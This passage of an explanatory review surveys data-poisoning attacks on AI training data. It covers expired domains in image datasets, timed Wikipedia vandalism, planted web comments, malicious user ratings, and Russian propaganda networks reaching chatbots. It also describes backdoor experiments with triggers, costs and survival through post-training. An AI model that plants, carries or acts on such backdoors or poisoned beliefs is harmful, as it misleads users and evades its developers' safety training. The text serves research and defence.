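When a dataset is only a list of web addresses, anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what people download from it. Most of the ten such datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined pair the address of a picture with a caption. The buyer can replace the picture but not the caption, which is part of the published list. Publishing only a list saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems, but people may download the pictures years later, when some of the domains have expired.

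For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 41,000 of its 408 million pictures. The paper gives two slightly different sets of figures for a budget of $1,000, but in both, the share ranges from 0.01% or 0.02% of some datasets to more than 0.5% of others. Older datasets were generally the most exposed, but even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because some of the domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers took to collect it.

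The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and watched who requested the pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They sent back only error messages and ran the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M, where swapping 1,000 pictures for each target made a model mislabel six out of ten chosen images.

They found no sign that anyone had used this method. The closest case was a domain reseller whose site returned an advert for every image request.

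Dataset makers can prevent the attack by publishing a hash of each picture, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. Download software can then discard any picture that doesn't match its hash. Six datasets now include hashes, and the researchers added a check to the most popular download tool. But hashes also change when websites resize or recompress pictures for legitimate reasons. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, and many users would rather keep those pictures and go without the protection.

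The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked that protection, including three released after they first published their warning.

Lapsed domains matter less for language models. Common Crawl saves the text of each page, so someone who buys a domain later can't change what the archive already holds.

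### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and offers official snapshots instead. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but any that is present when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently.

In 2022, a program copied the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. It worked through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace, taking almost a day. Using earlier copies, Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They also found that about a third of reversed edits had lasted more than an hour.

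Combining these figures, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. Across other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets because their snapshots take less time and vary less. Wikipedia would block anyone who tried to vandalize thousands of articles at once, so the realistic danger is a few repeated edits to articles the attacker cares about.

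The researchers made no edits. They reported the problem to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and suggested either copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

The foundation has since changed its system for other reasons. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), the foundation ended the mid-month snapshots in January 2026 and introduced a new kind of export that it considers more stable. The discussion doesn't mention poisoning, and the old system still produces the main file of current articles. Attackers now have half as many opportunities, but nobody seems to have checked whether the timing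 is still as predictable.

### Comments under other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only a small part of the training data, so Graf and colleagues looked for a way to add text elsewhere on the web and chose comment sections.

Suppose someone posts a comment praising the Brindle kettle under a recipe on a food blog. The comment reaches the training data only if the page accepts comments, the extraction program keeps the comment, and the whole page then passes the filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the probability of each step and multiplied the results.

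The researchers began with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release. They used software to search the pages for signs of a comment system, such as the one built into the blogging software WordPress, and found one on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of pages with comments, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers, averaging about 37 words. They then ran the extraction program used for Dolma 3, which kept the planted text in 71.9% of cases. When they applied Dolma 3's filters, 5.5% of the remaining pages passed.

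The chance that a random page from the crawl would carry a planted comment into the dataset is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% and doesn't explain the difference.

That sounds negligible, but Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor. At 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the dataset takes about 190,000 random pages:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
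|---|---|---|
| Random pages from the crawl | | 190,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

Most of the 190,000 pages have no comment section, which rules them out. The attacker would have to post only about 6,500 comments, which automated software could easily do.

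The filters judge the page as a whole, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with planted comments passed about as often as pages with their original comments (5.5% against 7.2%). Graf and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but this didn't significantly raise the pass rate. Whether a comment was true had little effect on whether it passed, and one that got through claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

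The paper points out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3's documents. But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has a comment section, which would mean about 73 million comments in a release of 2.14 billion pages. The comparison gives a good idea of how much of the web strangers can write on, but no real campaign would come close to using all of it.

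### How far to trust the estimate

The 3.4% includes comment sections that require an account. In a larger sample, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without one. If an attacker used only those pages, and they passed the later steps as often as the others, the chance for a random page would fall to about 0.03%. The attacker would still need about 6,500 comments, but would have to search more than 800,000 pages to place them. Creating accounts would get around this but take more work.

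A bigger gap is that nobody tested the attack on live websites. The researchers posted comments on their own copies of WordPress, set to allow anonymous comments, because posting on real sites could have harmed the people who use them. Real sites may have spam filters, limits on how fast someone can post, and owners who delete off-topic praise for products. If these blocked or removed nine out of ten comments before a crawler arrived, the attacker would need to post about 65,000 comments instead of 6,500.

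The crawler also has to visit the page again after an attacker adds text. Graf and colleagues sampled pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so their formula leaves out the chance that Common Crawl will collect a given page at all. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who called the archive's share of the web "very, very small". Attackers could choose pages that Common Crawl had visited before, but it might not return to them.

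Other factors make the attack look easier. A random sample includes many pages in languages that Dolma 3 leaves out, and a sensible attacker would skip those. A comment that stays up for years also has many chances to be captured, since the Olmo team drew on 104 crawl releases.

The estimate is much less informative about commercial models, whose filters are secret and could be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's. Companies' own crawlers may visit different pages. Some developers also have AI models rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish much more reliably than ordinary claims. Text that reaches the dataset may still not change the finished model much, although the preferences of small models that Graf and colleagues trained on planted comments did shift before post-training.

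Graf and colleagues make a strong case that Dolma 3's filters would not stop a large comment campaign. Website owners might stop one, but nobody knows how often.

### Why adverts fail

Graf and colleagues found that buying adverts doesn't get text into a training corpus, because the adverts never become part of the text that crawlers save. Adverts might otherwise be an easier route, since automated advertising networks sell space on a huge number of websites, and the site owners usually don't approve each advert.

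When someone opens a page, their browser first receives the article and an empty space for the advert. A program on the page then runs an auction among advertisers and loads the winner's advert into the space. Common Crawl saves the page without running such programs, so its copy has the empty space but not the advert. Among more than a million advertising spaces on 330,567 pages, the researchers found no text adverts. Almost 93% of the spaces were empty, and the researchers could not identify what was in most of the rest.

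Some crawlers do run the programs on a page, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. This time most of the advert spaces filled up, but about three-quarters of them held a frame whose contents the browser keeps separate from the rest of the page. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but none of it came from an advertiser. Two-thirds of that text was topic suggestions that Google shows when it has no advert to display, and the rest was stray code.

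The study excluded sponsored articles, which site owners approve and publish like their other articles. An extraction program has no obvious reason to remove them. A company that wants its claims in training data would therefore do better to pay for an article about its product than for a banner ad, although nobody has measured how often such articles survive extraction.

### Code repositories

People who publish code can try to get it into training data directly. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes how one team chose public software projects for a training dataset. The team started with projects whose licences allow reuse and kept those in which at least 20% of the code files use another file from the same project. It dropped very large projects, projects containing secret keys for online services, and files with answers to well-known coding tests.

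These rules favour well-connected code and prevent some embarrassing mistakes, but none of them checks whether a program is safe or its author honest. A tidy project with one hidden flaw could pass them all. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) warns that attackers can disguise harmful material as legitimate projects. No one appears to have published an estimate for code like the one for comments, so it is unknown how much harmful code could get in.

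### Ratings from users

Chatbot users can choose the questions and rate the answers, though they can't write the answers themselves. If a developer trains on those ratings, a malicious user can reward false answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The simulated attacker wrote questions that led the model to give a false answer roughly half the time, and approved only the false answers.

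The researchers mixed 200 malicious ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and continued the model's training. In multiple-choice tests, the share of answers endorsing a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to 81%. Even with only 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time.

However, real users rarely give a chatbot two answers to choose from, and the false facts mostly disappeared when the questions were open-ended. Even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were malicious, the models went back to what they had learned before. It took 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000 to get false claims into 16% of the answers. A second training method also produced much weaker effects in the multiple-choice tests.

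After only 200 malicious ratings, however, 60% of the programs that the model wrote for open requests left out a basic security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, ratings are a poor way to spread a rumour about kettles but could plausibly encourage bad programming habits. The researchers could not test the safeguards that commercial developers use, and a company with millions of honest raters would presumably notice if half of its ratings suddenly came from one campaign.

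### Text that other people copy

Planted text can also spread without further effort from whoever planted it, because websites quote each other and people publish what chatbots write. The best-documented example began by accident. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, investigated "vegetative electron microscopy", a technical-sounding phrase that means nothing. It had appeared in published papers, and AI systems had learned it.

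Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that researchers examined GPT-3's training data and concluded that the phrase probably came from Common Crawl. Older models didn't produce the phrase, but Anthropic's later Claude 3.5 did. The researchers call such errors "digital fossils" because they are hard to remove once AI systems preserve them.

Chen and colleagues similarly worry that scam addresses may pass from one model's training data to the next after the original site has gone. Copying could help an attacker greatly, especially if other people reword the claim. But the attacker can't control it, and nobody has measured how often planted text spreads this way. The 0.13% estimate excludes this copying.

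## How much planted text changes a model, and does the change last?

Planted text can reach a training dataset without changing the model. The amount needed to change it depends on what the person planting the text wants, and later training may undo the change. Fendley and colleagues use "efficiency" for how little text an attack needs and "persistence" for how well its effect survives later training.

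Backdoors and belief shifts need separate answers. A backdoor usually relies on a trigger that hardly anyone else writes, so almost nothing else in the training data contradicts the planted text, whereas text meant to shift a model's beliefs has to compete with everything else in the training data on that subject. The best-known figure, 250 documents, comes from backdoor experiments, but people often apply it to adverts, rumours and propaganda.

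### Planted text as a percentage

Researchers used to measure planted text as a share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In most experiments, 0.1% of the data (100 million tokens) was planted text written to look like chatbot conversations.

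The researchers tried three backdoors, in which a trigger would make a model print gibberish, repeat its prompt (which might contain private information) or comply with a harmful request. They also tried to shift a model's beliefs without a trigger, so that it would favour one brand over a competitor or get a simple fact wrong. All the models then went through post-training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers.

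Three of the four changes lasted through post-training. When a prompt contained the trigger, models responded with gibberish up to 100% of the time, but without it they wrote as fluently as clean models. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived and worked better in larger models. The belief shift persisted for both brands and facts, and one model said that Texas was slightly smaller than California, making up an area for each. Post-training overwrote the fourth change, the habit of complying with harmful requests.

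The team then reduced the amount of planted gibberish. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001%, or a million tokens, was the lowest share that clearly worked. If the effect depends on the share, the size of large models' training data protects them fairly well, because someone would have to plant 59 million tokens to reach 0.001% of a pretraining run as long as Olmo 3's.

### 250 documents at every size

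Souly and colleagues suspected that the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of data. They tested each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents in turn, scattered at random through the data. They trained each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

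Each planted document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then hundreds of random tokens. To find out whether a model had learned to print gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

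Perplexity is the average error used in pretraining, expressed as a number of choices. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing each time among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse.

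The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model with the standard amount of text, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

A hundred documents failed in the smallest model, even though they made up about 0.0014% of its data, nearly nine times the share that succeeded in the largest model. This rules out a fixed percentage of the data as the threshold for success, but is consistent with a fixed number of documents.

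The older results also fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage of planted text was always the same number of tokens, and their experiment could not separate the effects of percentage and number. A million planted tokens clearly worked, but 100,000, the next smaller amount they tested, did not. The 420,000 tokens in the later study fall between these amounts.

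The choice of measure makes an enormous difference for large training runs:

| Training run | Total tokens | 0.001% of the total | 420,000 tokens as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion | 120,000 | 0.0035% |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 2.6 million | 0.00016% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 5.93 trillion | 59 million | 0.000007% |

One likely reason the number stays constant is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so another billion tokens about football or tax law hardly affect what the model has learned to do after it. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may make up for some of the dilution.

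### Other backdoors need other numbers

Printing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant, so Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, which requires it to keep writing sensibly. To save money, they took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with planted passages mixed in.

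Success again depended mainly on how many planted passages the model was trained on, even when their share of the text varied from 0.1% to 5%. However, training adjusts the model once per batch of texts, and when a batch contained many planted passages, more of them were needed in total. The researchers suspect that success requires a certain number of separate adjustments.

Another test used batches made up entirely of planted passages, at three points in Pythia's training. About four batches were enough each time, regardless of how much clean text the model had already been trained on. Each batch held 1,024 passages, so four contained about 4,100. This isn't a minimum, because packing the passages together was inefficient, but the figure of 250 clearly doesn't apply to every behaviour and every way of planting it.

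Post-training data follows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. If *n* is the total number of training examples and *β* the number of planted ones, the equation that best fitted the results was:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−*k*), where *k* = 0.86^*β*

By this equation, an 80% success rate takes about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other equations might fit almost as well. They found the same general pattern when they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This took between 50 and 90 planted examples whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Few outsiders can write directly into a developer's post-training data, although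 a dishonest contractor might be able to.

### Do backdoors last?

Further training on clean text weakens a backdoor, but slowly. When Souly and colleagues stopped adding planted passages and trained Pythia for at least 1,700 more steps, the trigger gradually became less reliable. The speed depended on how they had distributed the passages, in ways they couldn't explain. One version faded faster than another at first but was later the more reliable of the two. Clean training also made phrases that resembled the trigger less likely to set off the backdoor. This happened sometimes at first but soon became rare, which would make the backdoor harder for a tester to find by accident.

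Fine-tuning removed backdoors more thoroughly in some tests. When the Llama model was trained on all the planted examples first and then on about 100,000 harmless ones, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero.

The researchers also ran a simplified version of safety training on the models that switched to German. Since German stood in for bad behaviour, they trained the models on German questions with English answers. With 2,000 of these examples, the backdoor in Pythia almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

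This is encouraging, but the training targeted exactly the behaviour that the researchers had planted. Real developers do something similar when they train a model to refuse harmful requests, which probably explains why the backdoor that undermined refusals didn't survive in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. They have no similar reason to train a model to avoid gibberish, because a normal model doesn't produce any. Backdoors that developers don't think to train against may therefore be the most likely to last.

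The poisoning failed to make models comply with harmful requests, but it still affected their responses. After the trigger, the poisoned models often wrote incoherent text, while clean models refused normally. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only 5% of the usual amount of data, may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour, and that more capable models might learn it.

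A 2024 experiment led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic gives some support to that worry. Souly and colleagues report that backdoors in a Claude model survived standard post-training, including reinforcement learning, and survived better in larger models and in those that reasoned privately before answering. But Hubinger's team inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning a finished base model, which gives an attacker far more control than publishing web pages does. Neither experiment shows whether a backdoor planted through a few hundred web pages would survive a commercial developer's full post-training.

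### Making a model prefer a brand

Marketers and propagandists usually want to shift a model's beliefs, since ordinary users will never type a secret trigger. Graf and colleagues tested how planted comments affect a model's preferences between Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one company. They planted many copies of 40 of these and kept the other 20 for testing.

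The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. For each test question, the researchers compared the probability a model assigned to an answer praising the promoted brand with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the brand names swapped. A model with no preference would assign the higher probability to the answer praising the promoted brand about half the time.

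These results are for the largest model. The token and comment counts are estimates, based on a training run of 52 billion tokens and comments of about 37 words, or 50 tokens.

| Planted share | Planted tokens | Equivalent in comments | Preference before post-training | Preference after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 520,000 | 10,000 | 63.7% | 53.6% |
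| 0.01% | 5.2 million | 100,000 | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 52 million | 1 million | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Text equivalent to about 10,000 comments shifted the base model's preference by 11 points. Ten times as much text added another 7.5 points, and another tenfold increase made almost no difference.

Post-training removed most of the effect. With 0.001% planted text, the remaining difference was 2.3 points, which could easily be chance in a test with 20 questions per pair of brands. But the difference was positive at all five model sizes, so a small effect probably remained. Planting a hundred times as much text barely increased the difference.

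Larger models kept less of the shift after post-training. At the highest dose, the smallest model retained about 40% of it and the two largest retained less than 15%. Hubinger's team found the opposite for backdoors, so findings about one kind of change may not apply to the other.

The planted text in these results had the labels "User" and "Assistant", like a chat transcript, but few real comments look like that. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, the base models shifted by about as much as before. After post-training, however, even a million planted comments, or 0.1% of the training text, apparently had no effect that a user would notice on the largest model, which scored 0.3 points below the clean model.

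Some of the loss may come from how the researchers tested the models. They questioned each base model in the same format as its planted text, but used a chat format after post-training. A preference tied closely to the original format might still be in the model without showing up in chat. Belief shifts lasted better in experiments by Zhang and colleagues on models of up to 7 billion parameters. That team used five chat formats in its planted text and different post-training data, and either could account for the difference.

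Both teams also measured to which of two prepared answers a model assigned the higher probability. An open question about cars allows many other answers. In the experiments on user ratings by Hillel and colleagues, most planted facts disappeared from the answers when the questions were open-ended.

### Does a belief shift depend on number or share?

Graf and colleagues set their doses as percentages, but their models read different amounts of text, so the results can also be roughly compared by number of planted tokens. With about 260,000 to 280,000 planted tokens, preference rose by 9.5 points in the 65-million-parameter model and by 11.1 in the 709-million-parameter model, which had read 11 times as much text. With about ten times as many planted tokens, the increases were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The results were less similar in another pair, where 500,000 to 600,000 planted tokens shifted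 the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points and the largest model by only 11.2.

Before post-training, the number of planted tokens seems to predict these belief shifts better than their share of the training data does. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of a larger model. The test was also unusually favourable to whoever planted the text, because very few web pages use wording close to the test questions to discuss whether pilots prefer Boeing to Airbus.

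If people write about a subject constantly, a larger dataset will contain more competing text about it. The amount of planted text would probably have to grow too, as the number of altered pictures did for Nightshade.

If the effect depends on the number of planted comments, the makers of the Brindle kettle would need the same 10,000 or so surviving comments in a dataset as large as Olmo 3's. If it depends on the comments' share of the data, they would need about 1.2 million, which would mean posting about 30 million at the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments. An obscure brand might do better than Citroën because hardly anyone else writes about it, but the preference would still have to survive post-training.

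### False medical claims

Wrong medical advice can do more harm than a preference for one car over another. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of The Pile, a widely used open dataset, with AI-written medical misinformation. They trained models on the altered dataset and had people judge whether the models' medical statements were harmful.

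The smallest dose that had a statistically significant effect was 0.001% of the training tokens, in a model with 4 billion parameters. According to the researchers' figures, quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8%. The false articles cost $5 to generate. The claim in Tangermann's headline that "the whole thing becomes compromised" greatly exaggerates this increase.

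The result is still worrying because the false articles affected the model even though the Pile also includes a large collection of medical research papers. The planted text also contained no trigger, so anyone who asked the model about vaccines could get the errors.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the tests researchers normally use to compare medical models. These tests, listed in the paper's supplement, include questions from medical licensing and entrance exams. Such exams cover all of medicine, so a model can give worse answers about one subject without losing many marks.

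Alber and colleagues also tried three simple remedies. They told the model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant research abstracts to read before answering, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful content. But the tests were small, and the second remedy used only nine different abstracts, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit.

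The models also had not gone through the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant, and the researchers note that their remedies might work differently in models that had. In the brand experiments, most of the shift disappeared at that stage. The medical results therefore apply most directly to base models and to specialist models with little further training. They don't show how much of the misinformation a commercial chatbot would repeat.

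### Why 250 comments are not 250 documents

Graf and colleagues use the 250-document figure and their survival estimate to calculate how many pages an attacker would have to reach. The calculation gives a useful sense of scale, but it doesn't show that 250 surviving comments would change a model.

The most obvious problem is that the comments are much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues planted. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37-word comment has about 50. The 250 comments would total about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the amount that worked, and matching that amount would take about 8,400 comments. It is unknown whether total tokens are the right basis for comparison, because Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their typical length. If the effect depends on how many times the trigger appears in the training data, fewer comments might be enough.

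The planted content also differs. Each of the 250 documents had a trigger and a long run of gibberish, while Graf and colleagues estimated survival for readable questions and answers. A page with hundreds of random symbols under the article would be much more likely to fail the filters. When Graf and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the pages, as some developers do, planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%.

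So the text that changes a model most efficiently is also the easiest to filter out, while text that gets through more easily has a weaker lasting effect. A readable backdoor might avoid part of this problem, but it can't work if rewriting removes its trigger. In the same rewriting test, the trigger survived in only 6.7% of the documents meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, although the harmful answers usually remained.

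### Larger models and longer training

Size is one of two ways in which commercial models differ from the ones in these experiments, and the evidence on its effect is mixed. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models on examples that paired questions in African American Vernacular English with toxic replies. The models became more toxic towards people who wrote in that dialect but hardly changed towards people who wrote in standard American English, and the effect was stronger in the larger model. Abbas and colleagues also describe earlier research by Bowen and others, in which a 72-billion-parameter model learned hidden backdoors much more easily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

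These results come from fine-tuning, so they show how readily large models pick up bad behaviour, but not whether they would learn it from text mixed into trillions of tokens of web data. The dialect experiment also shows that a trigger need not be a strange phrase. If the trigger is the way some people normally write, the backdoor will affect them every day, and the argument that a trigger has no competing text no longer applies.

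The length of training may matter more than the size of the model. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues trained, a planted document appeared about once every billion tokens. If someone scattered 250 documents through a training run as long as Olmo 3's, they would be about 24 billion tokens apart. Clean training slowly weakens a backdoor, so if the gap were long enough, the effect of each document might fade before the next one appeared. The backdoor worked in the study's models even though this gap varied more than fortyfold among them, which suggests that it can tolerate a wide range of gaps. But Olmo 3's gap would be another 23 times longer, and GPT-6 Astra had even more training text.

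Planted text also need not contain the behaviour it is meant to produce. Souly and colleagues mention work by Bouaziz and others (2025), who used an optimization program to design training text that taught a model to give a chosen response to a secret prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the data. Developers could search the data for the prompt and find nothing. The demonstration required much more technical skill than posting comments.

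Developers could answer many of these questions themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they add harmless backdoors to their own large training runs, in different amounts, and check which ones remain in the finished model. A developer might, for example, train a model to respond to a meaningless phrase by naming a certain flower. The Jones Foods accident was effectively such an experiment, but a planned one would use far fewer documents and would show how many it takes to plant a backdoor in a commercial model.

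## State media and propaganda in training data

Governments can publish far more text than researchers have planted in any experiment, and chatbots sometimes repeat what governments want people to believe. There are three main explanations. The first is LLM grooming, in which propagandists flood the web with claims so that models will learn or cite them. The second is the data void, a subject on which little reliable text exists, so a chatbot repeats a poor source because no better one is available. The third is state control of the press, which can shape what models learn from text in the national language even if officials never considered AI.

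Grooming, data voids and media control can all affect a model at once, but their effects should differ. If grooming has changed a model in training, the model should repeat the planted claims even with web search switched off. Data voids should cause problems mainly on obscure subjects. Media control should affect answers about leaders and institutions, and the effect should vary with the language of the question.

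### The Pravda network

The usual example of grooming is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that look like independent news outlets and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* explains that the network republishes material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes an analysis by the broadcaster NDR, which found that the German site alone published more than 800,000 articles in three years. Telegram channels made up 80% of its sources.

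Few people seem to read the Pravda network's articles, so many researchers think that machines are the intended audience. Some Russian propagandists certainly aim to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The newsletter International Intrigue reports that Bloomberg obtained leaked documents in which a Kremlin-linked unit described creating 200,000 German web pages to influence the sources AI systems use. Neither Dougan's remark nor the documents show what the Pravda network's own operators want, but they make the researchers' suspicion reasonable.

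Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) made Dougan's remark famous in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit for NewsGuard, which rates news sites. They asked ten chatbots about false claims that the Moscow-based network had spread. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest.

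NewsGuard's audit did not prove that the network had got into training data, although many people took it as proof. The ten chatbots tested, listed in AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025), included Perplexity and Copilot, which look up web pages while answering, and NewsGuard itself referred to "retrieved data" in its summary. The audit also did not show how often the chatbots would have made the same mistakes without the network. According to Lawfare, NewsGuard had found a rate of 31.75% in July 2024 for a different Russian operation, which used fake local newspapers such as the "Boston Times". The similar rates suggest that chatbots were generally bad at recognizing false news, whether or not it came from a network with millions of articles.

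### Thirteen questions, asked 32 times each

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a reply published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, reports a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025. The researchers put 13 questions to each chatbot, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network. Only four did both, using a Pravda link to support the false claim.

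Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known false claims that major news outlets had debunked, and the last five closely followed very specific Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. NewsGuard's questions, which were also narrow, produced 14 of the citations, and the researchers' own narrow questions produced the other 20. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network when they find little else, and that most people will rarely ask questions this narrow.

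Both audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so neither can show what a model learned in training. The gap between 33% and 5% could have several causes. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, including less popular ones such as Inflection's Pi, and all its questions concerned the network's false claims. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting some answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard had a separate category for answers that debunked a claim, but it did not publish its coding rules, so outsiders can't check how it told the two apart.

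The reply rests on only 13 questions, asked repeatedly, and the researchers call it preliminary. It also assumes that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations on all kinds of subjects, but a propagandist might concentrate on obscure ones, where there is less competition. Alyukov and colleagues answer that the network doesn't seem to choose its subjects this way, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it.

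But anyone who publishes 3.6 million articles will fill many data voids without looking for them. Flooding puts the Pravda page there, and a search tool picks it because the void has few other sources. The reply does make it doubtful that volume alone has given the network much influence over subjects that reliable outlets cover well.

The Pravda network may also reach training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites cited in Wikipedia articles, which other websites often copy, and in X's Community Notes, which users write to correct misleading posts.

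### Audits from 2026

Newer audits have produced very different rates. The British think tank Demos tested five models on stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front organization under EU sanctions. Demos researcher Carl Miller reports in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the stories. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that another 31% used the stories without naming their source and 52% rebutted them. *Haversack of RAG*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objects that Demos asked leading questions and did not show that Russia had designed the websites to fool AI systems.

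GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers only subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Mistral Large gave eight answers. Some were yes, some attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, and at least one was that there was no evidence for it. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the ministry's claim but added that it could find no independent confirmation.

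Both models repeated contested claims in about 70% of their answers. That figure includes answers with a warning like Claude's. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers. These are the fairer figures to compare with other audits:

| Audit | Questions about | Answers supporting the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33.5% |
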